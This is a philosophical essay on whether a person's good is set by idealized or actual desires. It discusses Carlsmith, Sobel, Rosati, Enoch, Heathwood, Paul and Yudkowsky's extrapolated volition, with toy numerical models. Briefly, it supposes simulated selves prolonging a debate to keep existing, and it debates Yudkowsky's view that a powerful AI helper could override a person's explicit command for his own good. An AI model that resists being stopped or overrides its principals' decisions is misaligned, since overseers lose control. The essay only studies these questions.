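Gwern's reply works well if extrapolation is a way to discover what is good for Fred, but less well if it defines what is good for him. If something is good for Fred because his informed self prefers it, the informed self can't be wrong about what is good for him, and two informed selves who disagree make the same life both better and worse for him.

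Sobel's remaining objection concerns how the informed self would judge the actual person. Fred's informed self, having known far better lives, might see Fred's life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury. He might then conclude from the contrast that Fred would be better off dead, however good Fred's life was in itself. This objection relies only on the common tendency to judge a condition by comparison with a better one, whereas Chappell's seminar example depended on someone having an unusual horror of becoming stupider.

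Yudkowsky traces this tendency to a pattern described in prospect theory. People rate outcomes as gains or losses from their current position, and losses typically weigh 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains. Suppose that Fred's life has a value of 50, death a value of zero, and the informed self's life a value of 100. From the informed self's position, Fred's life is a loss of 50, which feels as bad as a gain of 100 to 125 would feel good. Rated as an outcome, Fred's life is still worth 50, which is better than death. Yudkowsky argues that extrapolation has to replace position-based ratings with ratings of outcomes, because position-based ratings lead people into circular preferences. With an accurate model of Fred, the extrapolation would also account for how much a modest improvement would delight him. An informed self who pitied Fred could also recommend raising him to the same level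 instead of killing him.

This seems a good answer to the particular bias, but Sobel's underlying complaint is broader. In a passage quoted by Murphy, Sobel argues that the limitations a full-information theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. If that is right, each correction that makes the advisor more reliable may also remove something that made his preferences relevant to Fred.

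### Why no informed standpoint is neutral

Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion by asking who the advisor would be. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) explains that someone who picks liquorice ice cream over peach has the same tastes afterwards, while someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. An ordinary person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully.

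The advisor therefore needs a character, and any character will favour some lives over others. A sympathetic advisor, for example, will feel the hurt that the obtuse man causes his friends, which an obtuse advisor will miss. Rosati thinks an advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that he had no personality of his own from which to prefer one. Norlin doubts that she proves such an advisor impossible, and thinks she shows only that trying to imagine him leads to vexing problems. The problems are smaller if the advisor only has to report which life felt more satisfying from within, since advisors with different characters who had lived both might agree. But people care about more than how satisfying a life feels, and the advisor's character still matters when he judges the rest.

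Rosati also doubts that the advisor would have any authority over the person. Someone who lacks empathy may not care what an empathetic version of himself wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. She thinks these theories also do a bad job of handling the question of what kind of person to be, because they identify people with their current motives. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are part of those motives. Fred's hope of hating nobody would then help to determine which informed self speaks for him. This is a good answer when someone's ideals agree, but someone who hopes to be both gentler and more formidable still has at least two informed selves who could speak for him.

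Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require complete information. If the advisor knows only what the actual person is capable of knowing, he can keep a recognizable character. He will then be one of several informed selves, each with his own character.

### A parliament of one person's selves

One could let the selves decide together instead of looking for a single advisor. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is right might imagine a parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain and vote. In the version for one person, an AI would simulate many Freds, extrapolated from different ages and along different routes. Some of them would sit in a parliament and vote, or trade votes, on what Fred should do. Yudkowsky called Bostrom's parliament the best model yet offered for the problem of too many voices.

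The parliament lets the voices reach a decision. It also avoids both problems with amnesia, because each member has lived only one life and has no others to forget or recover. It may not avoid the verdict that Fred would be better off dead, since members who have all known much better lives might all look down on his. Each member may also misjudge the lives he has not lived. Such errors might be acceptable in a method of finding out what is good for Fred, but not in a definition of it.

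Someone also has to decide which of Fred's possible selves get a seat. If most of his possible lives would drive him mad, most members chosen at random would be mad, and excluding them requires a standard of sanity. Giving more seats to the likelier lives would favour Freds who never went far from home. Giving one seat to each route would make the result depend on how finely the designer divides the routes. The members might also act in their own interests, by prolonging the debate so that they go on existing or by voting for whichever life would make Fred most like them.

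Even with the right members, the parliament needs rules, and Joe Carlsmith observes in *On the limits of idealized values* that people who propose such procedures rarely say what the rules would be. The members can't choose a voting rule by vote, because they would already need a rule for that vote. Few people would accept a parliament's decision as the final answer to how much one citizen's welfare counts against another's, and it is not obvious why its decision should be final among the selves of one person.

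### What stays fixed while the person improves

Carlsmith's main argument is about what the improvements are supposed to leave unchanged. He imagines a robot called Clippy, whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a part of its design he calls a utility function slot. An engineer could make Clippy more knowledgeable and intelligent, and confirm that it still had the same values by checking that the contents of the slot hadn't changed. But the engineer wouldn't need to improve Clippy to learn its values, because he could read them in the slot.

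Carlsmith assumes that humans have no separate part that holds their values. Their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are mixed together, and idealization is supposed to make this mixture coherent. So nobody can test a procedure for idealizing Fred by checking whether it preserved his values, because on the theory Carlsmith is examining, Fred's values are whatever the right procedure produces. Yudkowsky's proposal to replace a man's beliefs while keeping his values assumes that the two can be separated, and Carlsmith accepts that this may be an important point of dispute.

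We also can't test the procedure by whether it finds the truth about value, since on this theory no such truth exists independently. Enoch, quoted by a commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, argues that if a watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and people would have no reason to keep the battery charged. Yet some ways of changing a person are plainly not improvements, such as rewiring Fred until he wants only to eat bricks.

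Carlsmith uses himself to illustrate how much depends on the choice of procedure. A being with full information would need far more than a human brain, so he imagines a version of himself, called galaxy Joe, with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of complex patterns of light that bounce between tiny mirror-like machines and compute something that the present Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. The present Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe gravely warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

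In Yudkowsky's terms, galaxy Joe's wish is at long distance. The present Joe knows that he would share it if he went through the same procedure, but he can't tell whether the procedure would show him something precious or just replace what he cares about. He may also doubt that galaxy Joe is still Joe, though Carlsmith thinks the theory might not require galaxy Joe to be the same person. People can often check some of a human expert's advice and trust the rest. Galaxy Joe could easily prove that he knows more physics than anyone alive, but that would do little to show that the present Joe should want the light.

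### Three ways to choose the procedure

Carlsmith considers whether the facts alone, the person's present attitudes, or the person's idealized attitudes could justify the procedure, and finds problems with all three.

Most of the cases that make idealization attractive differ from Alfred's mistake about his robot puppy. Full information prevents mistakes like his, so it looks like a choice that the facts alone could justify. Carlsmith's Giovanni, by contrast, thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child. He also sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He can't consistently keep all three opinions, and he can't learn which to give up from any fact about suits or children. Carlsmith says that followers of David Hume, who hold that facts can't determine what people should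 want for its own sake, should have expected this. If the facts Giovanni has now can't settle the matter, learning the rest won't settle it.

Adding conditions to full information requires more choices. Giovanni might decide in a calm moment or while the thought of the child still moves him. He might give more weight to a simple principle or to his intuitions. If true theories tend to be simple, simplicity is a virtue in science, but that is no reason to value it where there is no independent truth. The order in which Giovanni learns things might also change the result. Carlsmith has some sympathy for the reply that a fully informed person is at least not missing anything. Still, few people deciding whether to put down a sick dog would defer to a galaxy-sized mind that had once been a dog, and it is not clear why humans would be different.

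A defender could instead use whatever way of reflecting the person already endorses. Yudkowsky partly does this by requiring that people be closer to who they wish they were. But people are often as divided about how to reflect as about anything else, and what they endorse might vary with the weather or what they had for breakfast. Carlsmith also asks why these endorsements should overrule a person's other attitudes. In his example, Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail, and wishes that she didn't. Most theorists would remove the sadistic desire, as Yudkowsky does with Fred's hatred of Steve, but since Harriet has both desires, they need a reason for giving priority to her wish not to have the sadistic one.

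The appeal to present attitudes also makes a person's opinions about reflection infallible. Suppose Fred endorses a procedure that would lock in his current beliefs before he had learned much. Most defenders of idealization would call this a mistake, but if Fred's endorsement settles which procedure is right, he can't be mistaken. Yet people do revise such opinions. Someone who learns that their favoured way of reflecting would make them give up something they cherish may decide that the way of reflecting is flawed.

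The claim that Fred would reject his procedure if he were more idealized uses his idealized attitudes to judge how to idealize him, which is circular until someone specifies which idealized attitudes count. An alternative is to require only that the person who results from a procedure endorses it, but Carlsmith thinks this test is much too easy to pass. Suppose one course of reflection would turn Fred into a hermit who values only solitude, and another would turn him into a politician who values only influence. Either man would be glad of the reflection that gave him his values, so both procedures pass, although their results conflict. Brainwashing could pass too, if it left Fred convinced that his new values were right. The test may still be useful for ruling procedures out, since one that Fred regretted afterwards would look suspect. Passing it is weak evidence because Fred judges the procedure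 by the values it gave him.

Adding more checks leads to a regress. Ten copies of Joe might think for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. But a hundred copies might catch mistakes that ten would miss, and the copies doing the approving could be checked too. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number. He accepts that a process with limited resources could still be worth deferring to, but he objects to treating any such process as the one that defines what is valuable.

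Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Carlsmith's essay that people could proceed by small steps, with the self at each step endorsing the next one. This rules out sudden brainwashing, which a person would endorse only afterwards, but the Fred who took the first step might still not have agreed to the hundredth. Christiano expected the method to help mainly with urgent and obvious problems, such as removing the risk of extinction, and to leave the hard questions about idealization for later. He also thought that even the first steps involve value judgements, because different ways of improving a divided person would balance that person's desires differently. Carlsmith agreed that the step-by-step process was a reasonable one to defer to.

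### How much agreement would be enough

These problems would matter less if most procedures gave roughly the same result. Carlsmith considers this possible and says it would be convenient, but neither he nor his critics can show that it is true. He is more confident that his ideal selves would partly agree. For instance, few of the plausible ones would want to maximize the amount of helium in the universe, however much they disagreed about galaxy Joe's light.

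An example in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism* compares Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, with Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. One commenter took the ease of this comparison as evidence that Sobel must be wrong about judging lives. Someone replied that deciding whether two simple computer programs will halt does not refute Turing's proof that no method works for every program. Sobel could likewise be right even though some lives are easy to compare, but his argument would matter little to someone who faces only easy comparisons. Another commenter suggested that lives may be incomparable when informed selves disagree about which to recommend. A good account of well-being might leave some lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness leaves some heads unclassified.

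As an example of partial agreement, suppose that Fred has inherited some money and five of his ideal selves rank three ways to use it. He could train as a doctor, give the money away and enter a monastery, or gamble it at a casino. All five rank the casino last, but they split three to two in favor of medicine over the monastery.

The casino loses under any voting rule that respects unanimous preferences, so Fred can rule it out without knowing which rule is best. Choosing between the other two options is harder, even though majority preferences can't form a cycle when every self ranks the casino last. Medicine wins by three votes to two. If each self gives two points to his first choice and one to his second, medicine wins by 8 points to 7. But if we add two selves who took a more religious route and rank the monastery first and medicine second, the monastery wins by four votes to three,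 or by 11 points to 10.

Counting the strength of preferences could also reverse the result among the original five. Suppose the three who favour medicine rate it at 10 out of 10 and the monastery at 9, while the other two rate the monastery at 10 and medicine at 2. The monastery then has the higher total, 47 to 34, if different selves' ratings can be compared.

The agreement about the casino is more robust, but it also depends on who counts as an ideal self. If some route produced a fully informed Fred who loved gambling, someone would have to decide whether he was an ideal self or an addict. And although the five agree that the casino is the worst of the three options, they might still disagree about whether any of the three is better than leaving the money in the bank.

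Carlsmith suggests that people might reasonably defer to any of their plausible ideal selves, if each of those selves would choose something better than they would choose without further reflection. If Fred was on his way to the casino, he would do better by all five selves' standards to pick one of them at random and follow that self's first choice, because even the two who dislike medicine prefer it to the casino. If those two thought medicine was worse, following a random self could leave him worse off by their standards. Fred can also stay away from the casino while he thinks about the other two options, but the agreement among his ideal selves doesn't settle which of those options to choose.

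## The view that the present person keeps the last word

Fred could also choose between medicine and the monastery without asking what any improved version of himself would prefer. Some philosophers think that his actual desires, properly described, already determine what is good for him. Others think that some of his values won't exist until he makes them through his choices, so an improved Fred can't report them yet. Both groups accept that Fred can learn from better-informed people, real or imagined, but they deny that an improved Fred's wishes settle the matter.

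### What an idealized desire would track

David Enoch makes the comparison with a watch in "Why Idealize?" (2005). He argues that improving Fred's judgement makes sense only if there are independent facts about value for it to detect, which subjectivists deny.

Enoch also rejects some less obvious justifications, which Sobel sets out. Idealized desires may match our judgements about what benefits people more closely than actual desires do, but so would many possible theories, and Enoch thinks a theory needs more in its favour than its results. Lewis points out that people already test their desires by imagining things more fully. Enoch replies that they do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, that value is independent of them. He concedes that his argument does little to undermine subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. This is a large concession, since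 Sobel counts Brandt, Railton, Williams and Lewis among these subjectivists.

Sobel answers that informed desires respond to what the options are really like, and he illustrates this with the ice cream test. If Fred wants a life at sea because he pictures warm harbours, his desire is not, in Sobel's sense, really for the cold and repetitive life he would get. Sobel also doubts that subjectivists chose full information to get the answers they already wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, which would make full information a poor way to secure those answers.

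Enoch thinks subjectivists should start from actual desires, because they want a person's good to engage that person as she is. Sobel replies that people rarely feel alienated from the desires they would have with more information. A visitor who asks locals where to eat doesn't feel threatened that their answer may change what she wants. She might feel more alienated from a theory that counted all her actual desires, including those she disowns. Enoch maintains his objection in a later reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

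Sobel's answer seems right about information, but it supports less idealization than most defenders want. It gives a reason to correct Fred's picture of life at sea, but not to make him cleverer or kinder, except where this would help him picture his options. Sobel also accepts that an idealization loses this support if it can't give an accurate forecast of the options, and his own 1994 objections were meant to show that full information often can't.

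### The glass of petrol without an informed self

Most philosophers who define well-being by desire no longer count actual desires. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) calls this an apparent consensus and argues against it. On his theory, a person's well-being consists in getting what they actually desire. Murphy argues that the theory has a principled way to handle desires that rest on false beliefs. He also argues that a desire should not be discounted merely because a false belief helped cause it. Fred might have gone to sea because an uncle lied to him about the pay, and might love the sea even after learning the truth. It would be odd to say that his love of the sea counts for less because a lie led him to it.

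This view can accommodate Williams's man with the glass of petrol, who actually wants to drink what is in the glass, but only because he thinks it is gin. Drinking it would leave his desire for a gin and tonic unsatisfied, and we can see this without consulting a fully informed version of him. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, generalizes the point by counting only actual intrinsic desires. On Hubin's view, the man's disgust at the first mouthful is evidence that he never wanted petrol for its own sake, but it isn't what makes this true. Enoch thinks Hubin still has to explain why intrinsic desires count and others don't. In the petrol case the explanation is easy, since the man cares about the contents of the glass only as a means to drinking gin.

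Some of the difficulty comes from the word "desire". In an example from *theorizing about desire* (2008), someone mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. In ordinary speech this person wants to eat the apple, but a theory on which satisfying desires is good for people should not count this one. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) likewise counts actual desires and excludes some things people call desires, though he has come to doubt that only intrinsic desires matter. A father may badly want to see top marks on his son's school report. Even if the marks matter to him only as a means to something else, seeing them still seems good for him.

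One can still explain why drinking the petrol is bad for the man without the restriction to intrinsic desires, by counting everything he wants over time. Heathwood describes a version of the theory on which the best outcome for someone is the one with the greatest balance of satisfied over frustrated desires. Drinking the petrol satisfies the man's wish to drink from the glass, but it frustrates his wish for gin and then many wishes to stop being sick. The same reasoning explains why marrying the incompatible sweetheart would be bad for the woman who longs to do it, since one satisfied desire would lead to years of frustrated ones. It can also explain why pineapple would be good for someone who has no desire to taste it, if the first mouthful makes them want more.

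But adding up desires can give absurd results. In a case from Derek Parfit that Heathwood discusses, someone injects a man with an addictive drug and supplies him with it for life. Every morning he wakes with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which he satisfies at once. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and he otherwise lives as before. He satisfies thousands more desires than he would have without the drug, yet it is hard to believe the drug has improved his life.

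Heathwood's solution is to distinguish two senses in which people want things. In the behavioural sense, a person wants something if they are disposed to try to get it. In the other sense, the thing genuinely appeals to them, and Heathwood thinks only this sort of desire matters to well-being. Satisfying an addict's desire for an injection does not make him better off if the injection has no appeal for him. Heathwood applies the distinction to a smoker who spends a month resisting constant cravings because he fears cancer, and then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. Not smoking was what he most wanted, and he managed it all month, but he was miserable. A defender of idealized desires could say that he would not have wanted to abstain if he had known he was about to die. Heathwood instead explains why the month was bad by saying that the cigarettes appealed to him and abstaining never did, which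 does not require imagining that he knew about his death.

Genuine attraction doesn't solve the petrol case by itself, because a thirsty man may find the glass in front of him very appealing. Heathwood would still need to rely on the man's other desires, including those he has after drinking the petrol. Heathwood also thinks theories based on idealized desires are untenable, but he doesn't defend that claim in this article.

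Eden Lin reaches a similar conclusion in "Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize" (2019). He proposes judging each possible life by the attitudes the person has in that life, a view he calls same world subjectivism. In the life where the man drinks the petrol, he is revolted by it, and in the life where someone tries pineapple, they enjoy it. No informed self has to compare the lives from outside. Like the earlier proposal to judge lives by how people feel while leading them, this view has to explain why the heroin addict's enthusiasm doesn't count. Lin argues only that subjectivists don't have to idealize. He isn't a subjectivist himself, partly because he thinks subjectivist theories give implausible results about the well-being of newborn infants (Lin 2021, *Philosopher Spotlight*).

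Under all these theories, someone still has to know what is in the glass, but that could be a bartender who smells the petrol rather than an improved version of the man. The bartender can work out what the man's actual desires require. An AI in the same role would have to learn about the world and predict how the man will feel later, which is difficult, but it would not have to decide what he would be like with a better mind.

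### Values that do not exist yet

The bartender can help because the man already wants gin, but Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet have. Her main example is a student in a music appreciation class who suspects that classical music is worth loving but mostly finds it dull. The student may need the prospect of a good grade to get through a long symphony, but she would be disappointed if a grade was all she got. Callard says the student has a proleptic reason, a provisional reason that stands in for one she can't yet fully grasp. An ambitious person, by contrast, pursues something, such as wealth or fame, whose value they think they already understand.

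This is a problem for anyone who wants to consult the student's informed self. Learning facts about sonatas won't make her love music. But if full information includes knowing what it is like to love music, her informed self has already finished the work she is just starting. Another informed self might have spent the same years learning to love mathematics. The value she chooses to work towards seems to partly determine which of these selves has the better claim to speak for her.

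Callard gives the present person the last word only in some senses. The student treats her present taste as defective and tries to live up to the taste she hopes to acquire, so her future self sets the standard. But she has to do the work of acquiring that taste herself, and Callard thinks that through this work she helps to make herself into a person with different values.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith gives the present person more authority. After failing to find a privileged way of idealizing anyone, he concludes that hypothetical selves have only as much authority as a person chooses to grant them. He accepts that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, as with the glass of petrol, but he suspects that such cases make idealization look more useful than it is. In a harder case, Denny knows that giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation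 would probably save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to donate. Denny isn't missing a fact about the piano or the charity, so someone has to decide whether what he would want after imagining the lives vividly should count for more than what he ordinarily wants.

Carlsmith thinks this sort of decision remains even after a person has learned everything. Suppose Fred should do whatever he would do with full information, and he now has full information. Then he should do whatever he would do in his present situation. But he is trying to do what he should, so the answer is circular. At some point he has to choose without deferring to another version of himself. Carlsmith calls this active ethics and contrasts it with passive ethics, which tries to match a standard set elsewhere. He takes the terms from the philosopher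 Ruth Chang.

One of Carlsmith's friends worried that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, even if every reasonable procedure led to it. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you," he writes. He still finds imaginary selves useful as advisors. He sometimes pictures a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and watch what would follow from each of his choices. The ghost has endless patience but is not much cleverer than he is, which makes Carlsmith trust it more. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. When he imagines the ghost copying itself and building a civilization, he still wishes the ghosts well but is less sure that their values are any guide to his.

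If a choice creates the standard by which to judge it, the choice may seem arbitrary, or at least impossible to get wrong. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out reply, but he expects such choices to at least differ from picking between two identical bales of hay, because the person choosing is not indifferent. That is true, but people also care a great deal about choices they later think were wrong.

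### Vetoes and commands

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on extrapolated wishes, but he was wary of letting people do so. In 2004 he wrote that in everyday life, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He thought people were bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. If a friend named Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's answer is final. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested, though he noted that society makes a dangerous exception for parents and children.

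Yudkowsky thought different precautions applied to a powerful machine. Suppose a genie explains to Fred that his wish is deadly, and Fred tells it to stop arguing and obey. Yudkowsky did not think granting the wish would help Fred, and he saw little moral difference between killing him with a genie and killing him with a bullet. So he based the friend's duty to stop mainly on the friend's unreliability, rather than on a right of Fred's to make his own mistakes. A helper who predicted better and meddled less would therefore have less reason to defer. Anyone who believes Fred has such a right will think the genie should at least refuse openly, instead of claiming to do what Fred really wants.

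Yudkowsky also suggested that a distant future self should find it easier to forbid something than to demand it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a far more advanced Fred would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons the present Fred can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this was probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes they have, but might not be a good reason to encourage them to fill their lives with cheesecake.

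To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a life full of cheesecake would be worth 100 to the advanced Fred if he values it, and there is an 80% chance that he does. The present Fred would have to give up things worth 20 to him. The expected benefit is 80, so a simple calculation favours the cheesecake. But if a cautious helper gives such an incomprehensible wish only a tenth of its normal weight, the benefit shrinks to 8, which is less than the present Fred would give up. If losing the existing cheesecakes would be just as bad for the advanced Fred, protecting them is also worth 8 after the discount. This is still worthwhile if the present Fred has to give up only 1 to do it.

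This calculation discounts both wishes equally, and the veto succeeds because obeying it requires little sacrifice. Yudkowsky also proposed that distance should weaken commands more quickly than vetoes, because a veto usually rules out a small part of the possible future, while a command steers people into a small part of it. There are exceptions. A warning never to have children is a veto, but obeying it could require as much sacrifice from Fred as any command, and a ban on eating anything except cheesecake is really a command.

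Yudkowsky wrote these rules for combining many people's wishes, but later in the same essay he moved them from the AI's starting design to a list of features that people might like a future society to have. He feared that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard to correct the programmers' early mistakes. He also wrote that a person's present decision should count for something, but that a future self's predictable horror might outweigh it. People's direct votes could take over as they grew wiser and their decisions came to match their volitions.

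He was equally unsure about giving the present a veto over the future. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists among them might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would still recoil from interracial marriage. If Americans of 1800 had held a veto, they would have blocked changes that many people now regard as moral progress. Similarly, few people of fifty would want to have given their fifteen-year-old selves a veto over everything they became.

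### Regretting having been taken at one's word

The hardest cases for these views involve people who got what they asked for and wish that someone had refused. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a boulder has trapped Ernesto, who will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He doesn't want to do it, though he would want himself to if he could step back and think calmly. Suppose instead that a rescuer offers to amputate the hand, Ernesto refuses, and the rescuer respects his refusal. Ernesto survives, but he loses the whole arm because of the delay. He later says that the rescuer knew he would regret refusing and should not have listened to him.

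A defender of actual desires can explain why the refusal was bad for Ernesto, because he will want that arm for the rest of his life. But this explanation relies on his later desires, so his desires at the time of the refusal did not settle what was good for him. The rescuer may still have been right to respect the refusal, since it was Ernesto's arm, but that is a claim about consent and doesn't follow from a theory of well-being.

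Carlsmith treats the prospect of regret as one more fact a person can decide how to respond to. But Ernesto thinks he made a mistake and can say what it was, because even under the boulder he cared more about his arm than about avoiding the pain. A mistake is harder to identify when the person's values have changed. Suppose Fred enters the monastery, gives away his inheritance and makes his friends promise to ignore any later request for help leaving. Twenty years later he begs for their help, and they keep their promise. If choices create values, it is unclear whether his friends should obey the Fred who made them promise or the Fred who is begging them now, since each is his actual self at the time he speaks rather than an idealized version of him.

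## Which facts are added, in what form and in what order

In his twenty years in the monastery, Fred gained three things that could be called knowledge. He learned facts that he could have read in a pamphlet, such as the hour of the first service. He came to picture those facts vividly, which a good film might have helped him do before he went. He also experienced the life itself, which he could not have done through a pamphlet or a film. Each of these can change his wishes when the others don't. Fred may still want to enter after reading the pamphlet. A film of a January night in an unheated cell may put him off, and a month of living there may make him want to stay for good. Anyone who asks what Fred would want if he knew more has to decide which of these counts as knowing more.

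### Words, pictures and corrupting truths

Brandt and Lewis both wanted people to have the facts vividly in mind, but the same facts can be presented vividly in different ways. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objected that they can move a person differently in words and in pictures. One of Brandt's examples is a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, whom Brandt advises to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose the professor reads a table of temperatures and journey times, then looks at photographs of the coast, and then watches a film of the freeway at six in the evening. Everything he sees is accurate, yet he could easily change his mind each time. Brandt describes the process, in a phrase Loeb quotes, as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic", but facts and logic don't determine how long the professor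 should spend on each presentation.

Sobel would inform people so that their desires respond to what their options are really like, and this gives a partial answer. The professor should see the street he would live on and the road he would drive on, in proportion to the time he would spend there, and he should look at Harvard in the same way. This seems a good way to forecast what a life would be like, but it helps less in deciding how much something matters. A photograph can make one child's illness vivid, but no photograph can make the illness of a thousand children a thousand times as vivid. People who rely on images may therefore neglect how many children are ill, though relying on figures instead may leave them feeling very little about any of the children.

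In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard described cases in which a vivid truth seems to make someone worse. An honest civil servant who refuses bribes might start to accept them if he dwelt on everything he could buy with the money, though everything he pictured would be true. In another case, someone who enjoys dining in company would lose the taste for it if he vividly imagined what was happening in the other diners' digestive tracts. It would be strange to conclude that his pleasure in their company was a mistake.

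Brandt counted information as relevant if having it in mind would affect what the person wants, so the facts about digestive tracts count, though a defender might object that digestion is irrelevant to whether dinner with friends is worth having. The civil servant could picture the people corruption harms as vividly as he pictures the money. Whether he stays honest would then depend on which picture affected him more, which seems a poor way to find out whether he values honesty. If the aim is only to define what is good for him, a defender could accept that the bribes would benefit him and say his reason for refusing them is moral. This reply is less useful to someone extrapolating his wishes, because one of the things he wants is to be honest.

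### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that a person can't learn some things from facts or pictures, however vivid. Someone who has never eaten a durian, a pungent Asian fruit, doesn't know what it tastes like. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Having a first child is usually both. Her most extreme example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say that they love it but that you can't understand what it is like while you are human.

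Paul challenges a natural way of making big decisions, in which a person imagines each outcome, judges how good it would be, and considers how likely it is. A woman deciding whether to have a child can't imagine the outcome well enough to judge it. She also expects that having the child will change the values she would use to judge it. If she now prefers her independence but would prefer parenthood once she was a mother, it isn't clear which preference should guide her. Paul suggests that she could choose partly based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

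The philosopher Richard Pettigrew responds to this challenge in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*. He points out that it threatens the idea that people can justify their preferences by citing how likely and how valuable each outcome is, but not the use of decision theory to test whether preferences are consistent. He argues that the woman can treat her ignorance of her own values as she treats uncertainty about the world, by assigning probabilities to it.

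Suppose, using invented numbers, that she rates a life without children at 60. She thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of rating motherhood at 100, a 30 per cent chance of rating it at 50, and a 20 per cent chance of rating it at 10. The expected value of motherhood is 50 + 15 + 2, or 67, so she should have the child, although she can't imagine what it would be like. She might base the probabilities on reports from parents similar to her. Paul objects that she would then be letting statistics about other people replace her own view of her future. That is a real drawback, though people accept something similar when they take a doctor's advice about an unfamiliar treatment.

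These probabilities leave open what to do about the change in her values. Pettigrew proposes combining her present values with her future ones, which requires a way to weigh her present self against her future selves.

A very capable AI would likewise help with one of Paul's two problems but not the other. With a good enough model of Fred, it could predict that he would love a child of his, so his inability to imagine this would not matter much. But the prediction wouldn't show that Fred wants a child now. He might love the child because he would learn how good it is to be a father, or because caring for a baby creates an attachment that he had no need of before. Fred's friend can add a fact about the boxes without changing Fred's values, but months of caring for a child would both inform Fred and change him, and it may be impossible to give him the information without the change.

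### When the order makes a difference

*On the limits of idealized values* gives an example of how one experience leads to another. A man falls in love with Suzy, a young doctor with a passion for Stoicism and cryptocurrency, and follows her to Delaware, where he starts reading Seneca and spends his evenings with libertarians. Someone going through an idealized process would eventually read every other book too, but reading Seneca first might still affect what they end up wanting.

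A toy model with invented numbers shows how the order of Fred's experiences could change what he ends up wanting. Suppose his attachment to solitude is measured from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. A silent retreat closes half the gap between his attachment and 1, and nursing a sick friend halves his attachment. If he goes on the retreat first, his attachment rises to 0.75, and the nursing then reduces it to 0.375. If he nurses his friend first, it falls to 0.25, and the retreat then raises it to 0.625. The same two experiences leave him preferring company in the first case and solitude in the second.

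Beliefs, by contrast, can end up the same whatever order the evidence comes in. Suppose Fred thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the monastery will still be open in ten years, which means odds of 1 to 1. He then gets two independent pieces of evidence. The abbot shows him healthy accounts, which are three times as likely if the monastery will survive as if it will close. Fred also learns that few novices have joined, which is a third as likely if it will survive as if it will close. Under Bayes's rule, he multiplies his odds by each of these likelihood ratios. Since 3 × 1/3 and 1/3 × 3 both equal 1, he returns to even odds whichever he learns first.

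| What changes | Start | After the first event | After the second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment: retreat, then nursing | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Attachment: nursing, then retreat | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Belief: accounts, then few novices | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Belief: few novices, then accounts | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The numbers after the first event are the same for the attachment and the belief. Someone who watched Fred go through only one event could not tell which kind of change was happening. (The evidence doesn't have to be independent for the order to be irrelevant. If the abbot's accounts already made it likely that few novices had joined, the news about the novices would count for less after the accounts, but a Bayesian who kept track of this would still end up with the same probability either way.)

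In the model of attachment, the order of experiences can matter more than who Fred was to begin with. If he starts with attachment *a*, the retreat followed by the nursing leaves him at (1 + *a*)/4, while the reverse order leaves him at 1/2 + *a*/4. The gap is always 0.25. A Fred who dislikes solitude and starts at 0.1 ends at 0.275 after the retreat and then the nursing, while a Fred who loves it and starts at 0.9 ends at 0.475, a gap of 0.2. If Fred alternated between the two experiences for ever, his attachment would settle at 1/3 after each spell of nursing and 2/3 after each retreat, wherever he started, so his answer would depend on when he was asked. This makes it harder to say that an extrapolated wish belongs to Fred because the process began with him. Weaker experiences would preserve more of the original difference, and nobody knows which numbers describe real people.

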